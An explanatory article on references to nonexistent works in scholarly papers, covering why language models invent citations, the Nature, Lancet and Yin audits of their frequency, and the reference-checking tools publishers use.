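# How scientific publishers automatically check for nonexistent references after Nature's April 2026 analysis

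## How references to nonexistent works arise

A nonexistent reference, also called a hallucinated, fabricated, phantom or ghost citation, is an entry in a scholarly reference list for a work that does not exist. Such references existed before artificial intelligence, but they have become far more common since researchers began writing with large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) estimated that more than 110,000 publications from 2025 contain at least one nonexistent reference, and reported that publishers were adopting software to find them.

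### References, databases and the route to publication

A reference identifies the source of a statement so that readers can look it up. It consists of metadata, the details that describe a work, such as its authors, year, title, journal, volume and pages. Most recent articles also have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that a publisher or repository assigns and that should lead to the work even if its web address changes. Bibliographic databases are searchable indexes of these details. Crossref holds the metadata that publishers deposit when they register a DOI, PubMed covers biomedicine, and OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar cover all fields. None is complete, so a work missing from one of them may still exist.

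Authors submit a manuscript to a journal, where staff or software first screen it for plagiarism, missing ethics statements and other obvious problems. An editor then sends it to peer reviewers, usually two or three researchers from the same field, who judge the work and ask for changes. The authors revise it, sometimes more than once. After acceptance, a copy-editor corrects the language and the style of the references, and the journal publishes the paper. Authors can add or alter references at several points in this process, so revision can introduce errors into a list that was correct at submission.

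### Why a language model writes a reference to nothing

An LLM produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) traces references to nonexistent works to this design. Training places words that tend to occur together close to one another in a mathematical space, which the model learns to use to predict sequences. Truth affects the output only to the extent that true sequences are also likely.

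References suit this process badly because their format is easy to imitate but their details must be exact. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain that a model asked for sources on machine learning takes tokens associated with the field (an author such as "Vaswani", a conference such as "NeurIPS", some technical vocabulary) and combines them in the fixed template that references follow. If the model has no search tool, it does this without looking anything up.

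A language model can usually reproduce the reference for a famous paper because its training text repeats the same string many times, which makes the correct continuation the likely one. For an obscure paper, the model has learned only the names and the citation style, and it makes up the rest. An experiment in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) fits this account. Naser gave ten models the same requests three times. Invented references tended to differ from run to run, so a reference that appeared in only one of a model's three runs matched a database record 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for one that appeared in two or three. All ten models also did worse when Naser asked for "recent" works than for "seminal" ones, and worse on structural engineering than on AI research, which fills much more of the training text.

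As a control, Naser also asked the same questions without requesting references, and the models produced no formal references in 3,030 answers. Asking for sources prompts the models to invent them, and stricter requests seem to make the problem worse. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems (Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot) write 36 academic-style documents. They found more invalid or inconsistent references when the citation instructions were stricter, and more unsupported claims when they were looser.

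The results can be very convincing. Naddaf and Quill printed an invented reference that an AI system generated in a 2025 study, a supposed review article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz (2022), with notes on each part:

| Field | What the reference gives | What is real about it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Schleider, J. L.; Abel, M. R.; Weisz, J. R. | Schleider has published research on single-session interventions for teenage mental health, and the other two have published with Schleider |
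| Title | "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" | The authors' genuine papers share some of these words |
| Journal | *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* | The journal exists |
| Year and volume | 2022, volume 18 | The volume number is plausible for the year |
| Pages | 351–378 | The range is plausible for the volume |
| DOI | Begins 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy | The journal's genuine DOIs begin the same way, but this one leads to no publication |

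Every part of this reference except the complete DOI holds up on its own. A reviewer who knows the field would recognise the names, find that the topic suits them and the journal suits the topic, and read on. The combination does not exist, but to discover that, somebody has to follow the DOI, search for the title or check volume 18. Joe Shockman, chief executive of Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, calls such entries "Frankenstein" citations. Xu and colleagues found a cruder example in a paper at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, a reference to "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the "Journal of Software Engineering", which sounds like a placeholder that nobody replaced.

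### How authors let one in

Nonexistent references enter the literature when authors leave a model's inventions in their manuscripts. An author may ask a chatbot for sources and copy the answer, or have a model draft a paragraph along with its references. Formatting is a less obvious source. When an author asks an LLM to put an accurate bibliography into the journal's style, the model may reword titles, change DOIs or add entries of its own. Naddaf and Quill write that this can happen without the author's knowledge. They also quote Chris Graf, research-integrity director at the publisher Springer Nature, on authors who could document that a tool such as a translation program had introduced the error. A nonexistent reference therefore shows that nobody checked the final list, but it is weaker evidence that the author didn't read the sources.

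When Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers, 41.5% of the authors admitted to pasting BibTeX entries (ready-made reference records, common in computer science) without checking them. This habit spreads errors, whoever made them first. Sixteen papers at three AI conferences cite a well-known 2020 paper, AugMix, under the same wrong title.

Some nonexistent references arise without LLMs. A paper from the 2022 USENIX Security conference, held before ChatGPT's release, cites an article called "Heimdallr" in the proceedings of a 2021 symposium, but Xu and colleagues checked the complete proceedings and found no such article. Still, the recent growth in nonexistent references strongly suggests LLMs as a cause. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in nonexistent ones after LLMs came into wide use. They were especially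 common in manuscripts whose wording showed signs of AI assistance, and more common among small teams and early-career authors.

### Five faults that need separate names

People use "fake reference" for several problems that require different tests. The first is a reference to a work that doesn't exist, and the Schleider entry is a pure example.

A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets details wrong. Early in 2026, Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, learned that an article in the *International Dental Journal* cited him, but he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a 2021 preprint (a paper posted online without peer review), but it named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Brett Duane, who co-wrote the dental paper, told Naddaf and Quill that an LLM had suggested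 the reference and that it had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected it in March.

A reference can also be accurate in every detail and still be bad. The work may be retracted, meaning its journal has formally withdrawn it, usually because the findings are unreliable. It may be irrelevant to the subject under discussion, or it may be on the right subject but fail to support the statement that cites it. In *Agent Skill* (Turner, 2026), Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, describes making this last mistake in a draft. In a passage about agreeing on expectations with a collaborator, he cited a 2009 article by Quentin Vicens and Philip Bourne on combining teaching and research, when he meant their 2007 article on successful collaboration. Both articles exist and the reference was formally correct, so only a claim check, which compares the cited work with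 the sentence that relies on it, can catch this kind of mistake.

Most of the confusion in the statistics comes from where studies draw the line between nonexistent and corrupted references. Xu and colleagues checked a reference to "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" that no database search could find. By hand, they located a paper by the same authors at the same conference, with a much longer title that spells out the abbreviations, so they classed the reference as an error rather than an invention. Medical audits of chatbots have drawn the line in different places. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* counts a reference as inaccurate if a human checker can still identify the original. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* counts a reference as "hallucinated" if at least two of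 three details (title, first author, year) are wrong, so the same list of references would get a worse score under this second rule.

### How often models invent references

In 2023, the researchers Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were to works that didn't exist.

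Linardon and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, repeated the exercise with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It wrote six reviews, one general and one specialised for each of three mental-health disorders, with 176 references in all. Of these, 35 (19.9%) were nonexistent, and Naddaf and Quill add that 45% of the remainder contained errors, often in the DOI, so fewer than half of the references were both real and correct. The number of nonexistent references varied by disorder, with 4 of 68 for major depression, 17 of 60 for binge eating disorder, and 14 of 48 for body dysmorphic disorder. This is a useful baseline, but GPT-4o is now several generations old and its error rate is out of date.

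Published rates of hallucinated references for newer models range from almost zero to 95%. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) is at the low end. The two Stanford researchers re-ran 50 widely cited findings about LLMs, including the 2023 reviews, on 20 more recent models. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a 2026 audit in neurocritical care (the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes), reports a much higher rate.

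| Test | Models | What the testers asked for | References to no real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Six mental-health reviews | 19.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models released December 2024 to September 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science | 14.2% to 94.9%, depending on the model |
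| Naser | 10 mostly small models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 | References in four fields | 11.4% to 56.8% with strict matching, 9.3% to 23.8% with looser matching |
| *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations* | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 | 300 references on neurocritical care | 28.3% |
| Queen and Zou | 20 models released July 2024 to September 2026, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The short reviews of 2023 | Rare in those two; some models still produce them |

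The upper figures need deflating before anyone compares them with the last row. Naser's are the clearest case. The test scored each reference out of 100 for its resemblance to the best match in a database (title 60 points, authors 20, year 20) and called everything below 80 hallucinated. But 58.3% of those "hallucinated" references scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had a web-searching model look up a sample of 75 from that band, it found 71 to be genuine. Counting the whole band as real brings the overall share down from about 42% to about 17%. Only 6% of the original failures resembled no indexed work at all. (Naser calls the strict rates conservative because a few of the lowest-scoring references also proved real. That seems backwards: real works on the wrong side of the line make the rate too high.)

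Xu and colleagues matched titles only, but miscounting is less of a concern there because a manual check of 400 references marked invalid upheld 98% of them. A bigger problem is that a model has to return thirty references even if it knows only six good papers on a narrow topic. The researchers describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens in real writing. Two models appear in both audits. DeepSeek-V3.1 fails 14.2% of the time in Xu and colleagues' test and 28.9% in Naser's strict one, while Llama 4 Maverick fails 45.8% and 33.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 does better in both, but each model's rate differs so much between the tests that a single "hallucination rate" means very little without the task and the matching rule.

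Only Queen and Zou's panel includes models from the GPT-6 generation. They label the 2023 finding "expired", meaning that by 30 September 2026 the fitted trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Since the original effect was 55%, the label alone is compatible with a rate of invented references as high as 11%. They also report a stronger result for GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a reference in answer to the old prompts. Turner (2026), in a commentary that shares their paper's title, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing the current frontier "at or approaching zero". On the news site Retraction Watch, the 28 November headline of *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly list of links, opened with the suggestion that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past".

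That is probably about right for the strongest models and ordinary topics, and the audits with high rates do not refute it, because they tested older or smaller models. Even the neurocritical care audit, published in 2026, tested nothing newer than GPT-5.3. A better objection is that Queen and Zou's result comes from one set of prompts, while both Linardon and colleagues and Naser found that models do worst on subjects with little coverage. Low rates on short reviews of assorted topics may not hold for a rare disorder or a small branch of engineering. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (2026) found nonexistent references from every chatbot except OpenEvidence, a medical service.

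It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from giving them a search engine. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, distinguishes chatbots that generate references from tools that look them up, and attributes almost all invented references to those chatbots. Resnik and Hosseini credit added validation steps with some of the decline, though they doubt that the problem will ever vanish. But online search made no consistent difference when Xu and colleagues switched it on for their 2025 models.

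Journals receive manuscripts that authors wrote some time earlier, using whatever model was available to them. Turner complains that a *PLOS One* article from April 2026 drew conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o; the journal had received the article in December 2025. Similarly, a manuscript that reaches an editor at the end of 2026 may contain nonexistent references that a 2024 model supplied.

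## What Nature's April 2026 analysis counted

The estimate of 110,000 publications is based on 65 papers. A computer program picked 100 papers out of a sample of just over 4,000, and *Nature*'s news team identified the 65 among them by hand. Naddaf and Quill then calculated what the total would be if the same share held across the whole literature.

### From 4,000 publications to 65

*Nature* worked with Grounded AI, which drew a random sample of 2025 publications from five large publishers: Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The company took about 67 publications per publisher per month, or 800 per publisher for the year, from Crossref and from Europe PMC, a repository of open-access biomedical articles. The sample covered all the publishers' subjects and included journal articles, book chapters and conference papers.

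Grounded AI then ran the reference lists through Veracity, its checking software. Veracity searches scholarly databases and the web for an exact match to each reference or, if there is none, the closest one. It classes a mismatched title or DOI, a wrong journal or missing authors as major issues, and lesser discrepancies as minor. A reference counts as especially problematic if Veracity can't find it even though it should be easy to find, for example because the databases cover the journal it names.

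Major issues can include errors in references to real papers as well as invented references. In *The fake citation landscape*, Grounded AI co-founder Nick Morley gives examples that Veracity found in published papers. One is a reference to an article on thyroid nodules that does not seem to exist, with a working DOI that leads to a different article. Another gives the correct title, journal and pages of a 2017 paper on human fat cells but credits it to three people who did not write it. A simple count of major issues would therefore mix nonexistent references, like the first, with corrupted ones, like the second.

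Grounded AI gave each paper a risk score to decide which ones to examine more closely. The score depended on how many of the paper's references had major issues and how likely it was that AI had produced those issues. To estimate that likelihood, the company had two AI models write 20,000 synthetic papers and noted the most common citation errors in them. Morley (2026) writes in a post, *Large scale hallucinated citation problem in published literature*, that the synthetic papers came from the ChatGPT API (the interface through which programs send requests to OpenAI's models). The score is therefore probably best at recognising errors typical of OpenAI's models.

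*Nature*'s journalists checked the references in the 100 highest-scoring papers themselves. They first followed the link or DOI. If that failed, they searched the web and, if necessary, the archives of the journal named in the reference. They called a reference invalid only if they couldn't find it in any of these ways, and they counted every paper with at least one invalid reference.

| Result of the manual check | Papers |
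|---|---|
| At least one reference to a work that does not seem to exist | 65 |
| Suspicious references turned out to be genuine | 22 |
| Undecided | 13 |

Veracity had flagged some of the 22 because of how their journals format references. The undecided papers cited articles in regional journals not published in English, for example, or had mismatched details that could plausibly be human error.

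Journalists confirmed all 65 by hand and could discard Veracity's false alarms, so mistakes in the earlier steps can hardly have inflated the number. They did not recheck invented references that Veracity had accepted, or contaminated papers that the risk score had ranked below the top 100, so the software's errors mostly make the count too low. The manual check could have made the count too high if a real but obscure work escaped all three searches, but the journalists seem to have put such doubtful cases among the 13.

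### From 65 papers to 110,000

Sixty-five out of 4,000 is 1.625%, or one publication in 62. With about 7 million scholarly publications in 2025, the extrapolation is

65 ÷ 4,000 × 7,000,000 = 113,750.

(Naddaf and Quill write "more than 110,000", which leaves some room for a sample slightly larger than 4,000.)

Another random sample of the same size would have contained a few more or a few fewer such papers. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.2 percentage points for p = 0.01625 and n = 4,000. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 1.23% to 2.02%, or roughly 86,000 to 141,000 publications. The interval accounts only for this sampling variation, not for the affected papers that the journalists missed or for the differences between the sample and the literature as a whole.

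They checked only 100 papers by hand, although the analysis had found a few hundred more with some risk of hallucinated references. Naddaf and Quill expect that further checking would have revealed more cases. Morley goes further in a post, writing of "hundreds of thousands of papers". Even an extrapolation to 200,000 would require 114 affected papers in the sample, 49 more than the journalists confirmed. Some of these could be among the 13 undecided papers and the rest among the few hundred unchecked ones. That is quite possible, but it is a guess, because nobody at *Nature* examined those few hundred papers.

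The risk score also makes it likely that the top 100 missed some papers with fabricated references. The score rises with the number of bad references, so a paper with one fabricated reference among sixty ranks below papers with several. Most affected papers seem to have very few. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited biomedical papers and reported in *The Lancet* in May 2026 that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

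The choice of publishers probably lowers the estimate as well. Kathryn Weber-Boer, director of scientometrics (the statistical study of scientific publishing) at the company Digital Science, told Naddaf and Quill that the true number is "almost certainly higher", because big publishers have more resources for checking references than small ones. The choice of subjects may also lower the estimate, since one of the two sources, Europe PMC, is a biomedical collection, and other fields may have higher rates. Naddaf and Quill cite a study of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer-science conferences, in which 2.6% of the 2025 papers had at least one potentially hallucinated reference, up from about 0.3% in 2024. A second study found rates of 2–6% at four other computer-science conferences in 2025, though it also counted references with reworded titles.

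The sample also differs from the literature because each publisher contributed the same number of papers, although Elsevier publishes several times as much as Sage. An estimate for the whole literature should give Elsevier's papers more weight. This matters only if the publishers differ, and the analysis found no clear trend across them. Each of the five had more than five publications with references that the manual checks could not validate. However, with an average of 13 confirmed papers per publisher, the analysis could have revealed only a large difference.

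The total could also be too high. The 7 million publications include editorials, letters and other short items with few references or none, and these may have been rarer in the sample than in the literature. In addition, the nonexistent references in the 65 papers may not all have come from AI. *Nature* did not apply the same procedure to a sample of papers from before LLMs for comparison. Morley says that the citation problems of 2025 look different from those his team found before LLMs spread, which is evidence that AI is the main cause but doesn't provide a baseline to subtract.

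The estimate of 110,000 publications with at least one nonexistent reference is more likely to be too low than too high. It is less reliable as a count of publications with references invented by AI. The feature's subtitle is worded more cautiously, referring only to "tens of thousands of publications" that "might include" such references.

### Who had an interest in the result

Grounded AI sells Veracity to publishers, so it benefits commercially when many papers are contaminated. Morley openly makes this connection in *The fake citation landscape*, warning publishers that bad references endanger their reputation, calling the problem "entirely fixable", and telling them that Veracity found all of the article's examples. In the *Nature* analysis, Grounded AI drew the sample, ran the software and produced the ranking. It did not make the final decision on any of the 100 papers, which is the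 main reason to trust the figure of 65 more than Morley's hundreds of thousands.

Naddaf and Quill disclose a second connection. The Holtzbrinck Publishing Group operates Digital Science, Weber-Boer's employer, and is the majority shareholder of Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and was one of the five publishers examined. According to the feature, the news team is editorially independent of its publisher. Any influence from the shared ownership would presumably favour a low estimate, since nobody at Springer Nature gains from a high one, but Weber-Boer argued that the estimate was too low. Her reasoning about small publishers is also easy to judge without knowing who employs her.

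### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz came to the subject by accident. In an interview with the Chinese journalist 林 (Lin, 2026) for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"), he said he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal, and it had added a false reference. He researches AI and knew about hallucinations, so he checked all the references, but he missed the false one and the journal's editor queried it.

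His team's audit is much larger than *Nature*'s. It covers 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical articles. The papers were published from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) puts their total number of references at 125.6 million. Topaz and colleagues checked only the 97.1 million that had a PMID, PubMed's identifier for an article, and excluded the other 23%.

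CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from the infectious-disease news service of the University of Minnesota, describes the procedure:

1. The software looked up each reference's identifier in PubMed and Crossref and retrieved the record of the work to which it belongs.
2. It compared the text of that record with what the reference said, and flagged the reference if the two were too different.
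3. The flagged references went through a series of filters to remove false alarms.
4. For those that remained, the software searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If the cited work was in one of them, the reference had the wrong identifier and counted as an error. If it was in none of them, it counted as fabricated.

Topaz told Lin that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. With 97 million references, a system that wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 100,000 would produce about 970 false alarms. The filters, which included screening by an LLM, had to distinguish fabricated references from genuine ones with accidental errors or harmless changes, such as a shortened title. Independent human reviewers then validated the results and found a precision of 91%, so about 9 in every 100 references that the system called fabricated were not.

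The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the first number as 4,406, but this must be a typo that swaps two digits. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), the announcement from Topaz's school, gives 4,046, as do CIDRAP and *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of checking tools.

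| Publication date | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 |

In this table, the share of papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 to 1 in 277. The twelvefold increase mentioned in many reports of the audit is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. This number can grow faster than the number of affected papers because one paper may contain several fabrications. In the most extreme example, a 2025 paper in a cancer journal on ways of reconnecting the ureter to the bowel, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow surgical topic and named real urologists as authors.

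The rate of fabricated references was also 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Topaz considers this serious because clinical guidelines draw on reviews. But he also told Lin that reviews have longer reference lists, and the rates are per paper. A longer list has more chances to include a fabrication, so a reference in a review is not necessarily less reliable than one elsewhere.

Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious but objected to how little the letter contains about its methods. The team had validated the AI system on 500 records. Flemyng told Retraction Watch that confidence in the results depends less on the headline number than on how the system was designed, how the team assessed and corrected its errors, and whether others can reproduce the work.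 This is a fair complaint about a three-page letter. The validation also estimated precision but not recall, as Practical Neurology notes in its summary of the study's limitations. About 360 of the 4,046 references are false alarms if the 91% precision holds throughout, but the team doesn't know how many fabricated references the system missed.

The share of fabrications the system catches is unknown, which affects the estimated level much more than the trend. If the system missed nine fabrications out of ten in both 2023 and 2026, the tenfold rise would still be correct. The rise would be misleading only if the system had become better at catching fabrications, or if the archive had added more journals of the kind that publish them. Topaz and colleagues mention changes in journal indexing as a possible contributor, along with more activity by paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers or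 authorship of them. In one surgical journal, the same two authors were at the core of 11 papers in a single year, with 15 fabricated references on topics as varied as gene-editing diagnostics, nanovaccines and gut bacteria.

Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University, Resnik's co-author on the paper about research misconduct, called the audit "simplistic" because it gives every fabricated reference the same weight. A false reference in an introductory sentence can be removed without consequences, but a review's cited works are its data, so inventing one amounts to inventing data. He also considers nonexistent references an easier problem than real works that authors cite inaccurately or selectively with the help of AI. These objections don't make the count wrong, but they limit its use, because the 2,810 papers include any with a fabricated reference, whether or not their conclusions depend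 on it.

### Why *Nature*'s rate is seven times higher

For 2025, *Nature* found one affected publication in 62 and the *Lancet* audit found one in 458, so *Nature*'s rate was more than seven times as high. Chance can't explain the difference, because even the lower end of *Nature*'s confidence interval, about one in 81, is over five times the *Lancet* rate.

The explanation probably lies mostly in the 23% of references that Topaz and colleagues left out. A nonexistent work has no PMID, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it had somehow acquired the PMID of a different, real article. Step 1 of the procedure relies on this mismatch. The audit therefore excluded the references among which invented ones should be most common.

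Some nonexistent references have PMIDs, and a reader who commented on the Retraction Watch article suggests that authors and their chatbots are mostly not responsible for these PMIDs. Few journals ask authors for PMIDs, so publishers or PubMed Central presumably add them later with software that looks for the nearest match, which is sometimes wrong. The same reader searched reference lists for entries that name both "Doe J" and "Smith J" as authors, and reports more than 300 suspicious articles. One of them, a materials-science paper, had at least nine apparently invented references with DOIs that do not work. The comment is anonymous, but its account of the PMIDs is plausible and would explain how the audit found any fabrications.

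To raise the *Lancet* rate from 0.22% of papers to *Nature*'s 1.6%, the excluded references would have to add more than six times as many affected papers as the checked references did. There are only 28.5 million excluded references, compared with 97.1 million checked ones, so by a rough calculation, fabrications would have to be about 22 times as frequent among them. Such a large difference would not be surprising, because some system had already matched the checked references to real articles.

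The other differences between the studies have effects in the same direction, though probably smaller ones. Topaz and colleagues examined biomedicine, while *Nature*'s sample included fields with heavier use of LLMs. The scale of Topaz and colleagues' study also required strict filters, and any filter that removes false alarms is liable to remove some true cases. *Nature* could let Veracity flag cases more liberally because people would check the 100 worst ones anyway.

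### An estimate that accuses no single reference

The third large analysis, an audit of 111 million references by Zhenyue Zhao, Yin and colleagues, also appeared in May 2026. They counted the references they could not match to any known title and measured how far this number had risen above its level before LLMs, without deciding which references were false.

The team took references from three collections of preprints and working papers (arXiv for physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv for biology; and SSRN mainly for social science and law) and from a random tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central. The software extracted the title from each reference and looked for a similar one in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. An LLM, GPT-4o-mini, then removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, which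 reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. Many of the remaining failures occurred because the software had extracted the title incorrectly, and a second attempt reduced the share to 1.54%. The team then looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a clear match there, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

Some genuine references still fail all these steps because they are oddly formatted or no database covers them. The failure rate stayed fairly steady from 2020 until late 2022. Yin's team uses this rate as the baseline and attributes any later excess to hallucination. If 1% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.3% had none afterwards (invented figures), the team would estimate that 0.3% were hallucinated, without having to identify which ones. This method does not count ordinary mistakes and database gaps as hallucinations, as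 long as they remain equally common.

A paper from 2025 cites newer works than a paper from 2020 does, and databases have had less time to index those works, which could produce a small rise in unmatched references without any hallucination. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of LLM writing also have more excess unmatched references (correlation 0.44). Yin and colleagues also report that their sensitivity tests gave very similar estimates.

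| Collection | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number in that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The arXiv data end in August 2025. Assuming the trends continued to December, the team estimates 146,932 hallucinated references for the year across the four collections. Nearly two thirds of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined only one paper in ten. They call the estimate conservative because a reference passes if its title exists, even if its other details are wrong.

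The figure of 146,932 is the number of references in four collections, so it can't be compared directly with *Nature*'s 110,000, which is the number of publications in the entire literature. A better comparison is the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference, which rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points depending on the collection. Even the smallest increase is slightly above the 1.6% in *Nature*'s sample, which supports the view that *Nature*'s figure is, if anything, low.

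The comparison with the *Lancet* audit is more direct, since both teams worked on PubMed Central. At the end of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked an average of 39 references per paper, so this is about 0.013% of references. Yin's team estimated 0.27% for August of that year, about twenty times as high. The two teams did not examine exactly the same papers, and an excess of unmatched titles is weaker evidence than individual references that a system has searched for in four databases. But a twentyfold difference is what one would expect if the *Lancet* audit's requirement for a PMID had excluded most fabricated references. The *Lancet* figures are best read as a minimum and as good evidence of the trend.

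| | Naddaf and Quill | Topaz and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Just over 4,000 publications from 2025, five publishers, all fields | 2.47 million open-access biomedical papers, 2023 to early 2026 | 2.5 million papers and preprints in four collections, 2020 to 2025 |
| What they counted | Papers with a reference that journalists could not find anywhere | References with a PMID whose title is in none of four databases | Unmatched titles in excess of the rate before LLMs |
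| Human check | The 100 most suspicious papers | 500 records | Many of the unmatched references, to find out why matching failed |
| Result for 2025 | 1 publication in 62 | 1 paper in 458 | 146,932 references |
| Main reason for a low figure | Nobody checked the papers below the top 100 | The audit excluded 23% of references | An invented reference passes if its title exists |

In both large audits, the steep rise begins in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues explain the delay by the 100 to 200 days between a biomedical paper's submission and publication. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yin and colleagues find that the steepest growth began at about the same time in preprints, which have no such delay. They suggest that authors who had used LLMs only to improve their wording began to get citations from them too, because by 2024 chatbots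 had begun to offer web search and research assistants that supply references automatically.

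## Which publishers check references and with which tools

Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley, the five publishers in *Nature*'s sample, all told Naddaf and Quill that they check references during screening and editing. This can mean that a copy-editor puts page numbers into the journal's style or that a program compares the references with a list of retracted papers, but both can miss a work that doesn't exist. To find nonexistent works, a journal needs an existence check, which searches for each cited work and compares the result with the reference.

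The table shows what publishers have said about their own practice. It includes dates because a tool planned in spring 2026 may now be in use.

| Publisher | Tool | Stage | What it tests | Status and date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOP Publishing | Veracity | Submission | Existence, relevance, retraction | In use at all its proprietary journals (April 2026) |
| Beilstein-Institut | Veracity | Submission | Existence, metadata, relevance, self-citation | In use (undated) |
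| Frontiers | In-house tool | Submission | Existence, relevance, retraction | In use (April 2026) |
| Elsevier: *The Lancet* journals | Not named | Submission and later | Whether databases contain the cited work | In use (July 2026) |
| Elsevier: other journals | Check Integrity | Before publication | "Citation patterns" | At some journals, others to follow (November 2026) |
| Springer Nature | In-house tools | Submission | Relevance, retraction | In use (relevance since April 2025); "actively exploring" nonexistent references (March 2026) |
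| Taylor & Francis | Not named | Not specified | "Problematic" citations | Investing in technology and staff (May 2026) |
| Taylor & Francis: *Review of International Political Economy* | iThenticate and manual checks | Submission | Existence | In use by one editor (April 2026) |
| Wiley | Edifix | Submission | Metadata, links, retraction | In use (July 2023) |
| Sage | Not named | Screening and editing | Not specified | Says it checks references (April 2026) |
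| PLOS | None yet | – | – | "Exploring options" (May 2026) |
| Episciences | Problematic Paper Screener | Submission | Whether cited works have known problems | In use (July 2026) |

### Publishers that search for each cited work

Kim Eggleton, head of peer review and research integrity at IOP Publishing, a physics publisher in Bristol, told Naddaf and Quill that IOP screens submissions to all its proprietary journals with Veracity, the Grounded AI software used in *Nature*'s analysis. ("Proprietary" presumably means the journals that IOP owns, not those it publishes for other societies.) Few other publishers have named the tool, the stage and the set of journals. Eggleton gave no results and said "we just don't know how big" the problem is.

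The Beilstein-Institut, a German foundation that publishes chemistry journals, also uses Veracity. Beilstein Journals' *Publishing Community and Sustainability* lists it among the services that its editorial staff already use. *Beilstein partners with GroundedAI to strengthen citation verification*, Knowledgespeak's trade summary of the announcement, says the software checks for mismatched metadata, references that lead nowhere, irrelevant citations and possible problems with self-citation. It also says that eleven "academic publishers and software vendors" use Veracity. That number comes from the seller's side and includes software companies that pass the tool on to their customers, so the number of publishers must be smaller.

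Manuscripts are confidential until publication, so a journal can't upload them to just any website for checking. Beilstein Journals uses an outside company, Grounded AI, to check citations. According to the journals' *Privacy Policy*, Grounded AI keeps the manuscripts in an access-controlled environment within the UK or the European Economic Area, processes them there with private language models, and uses only the data it needs to check citations. The effort of negotiating such terms may be one reason some large publishers prefer to build their own tools.

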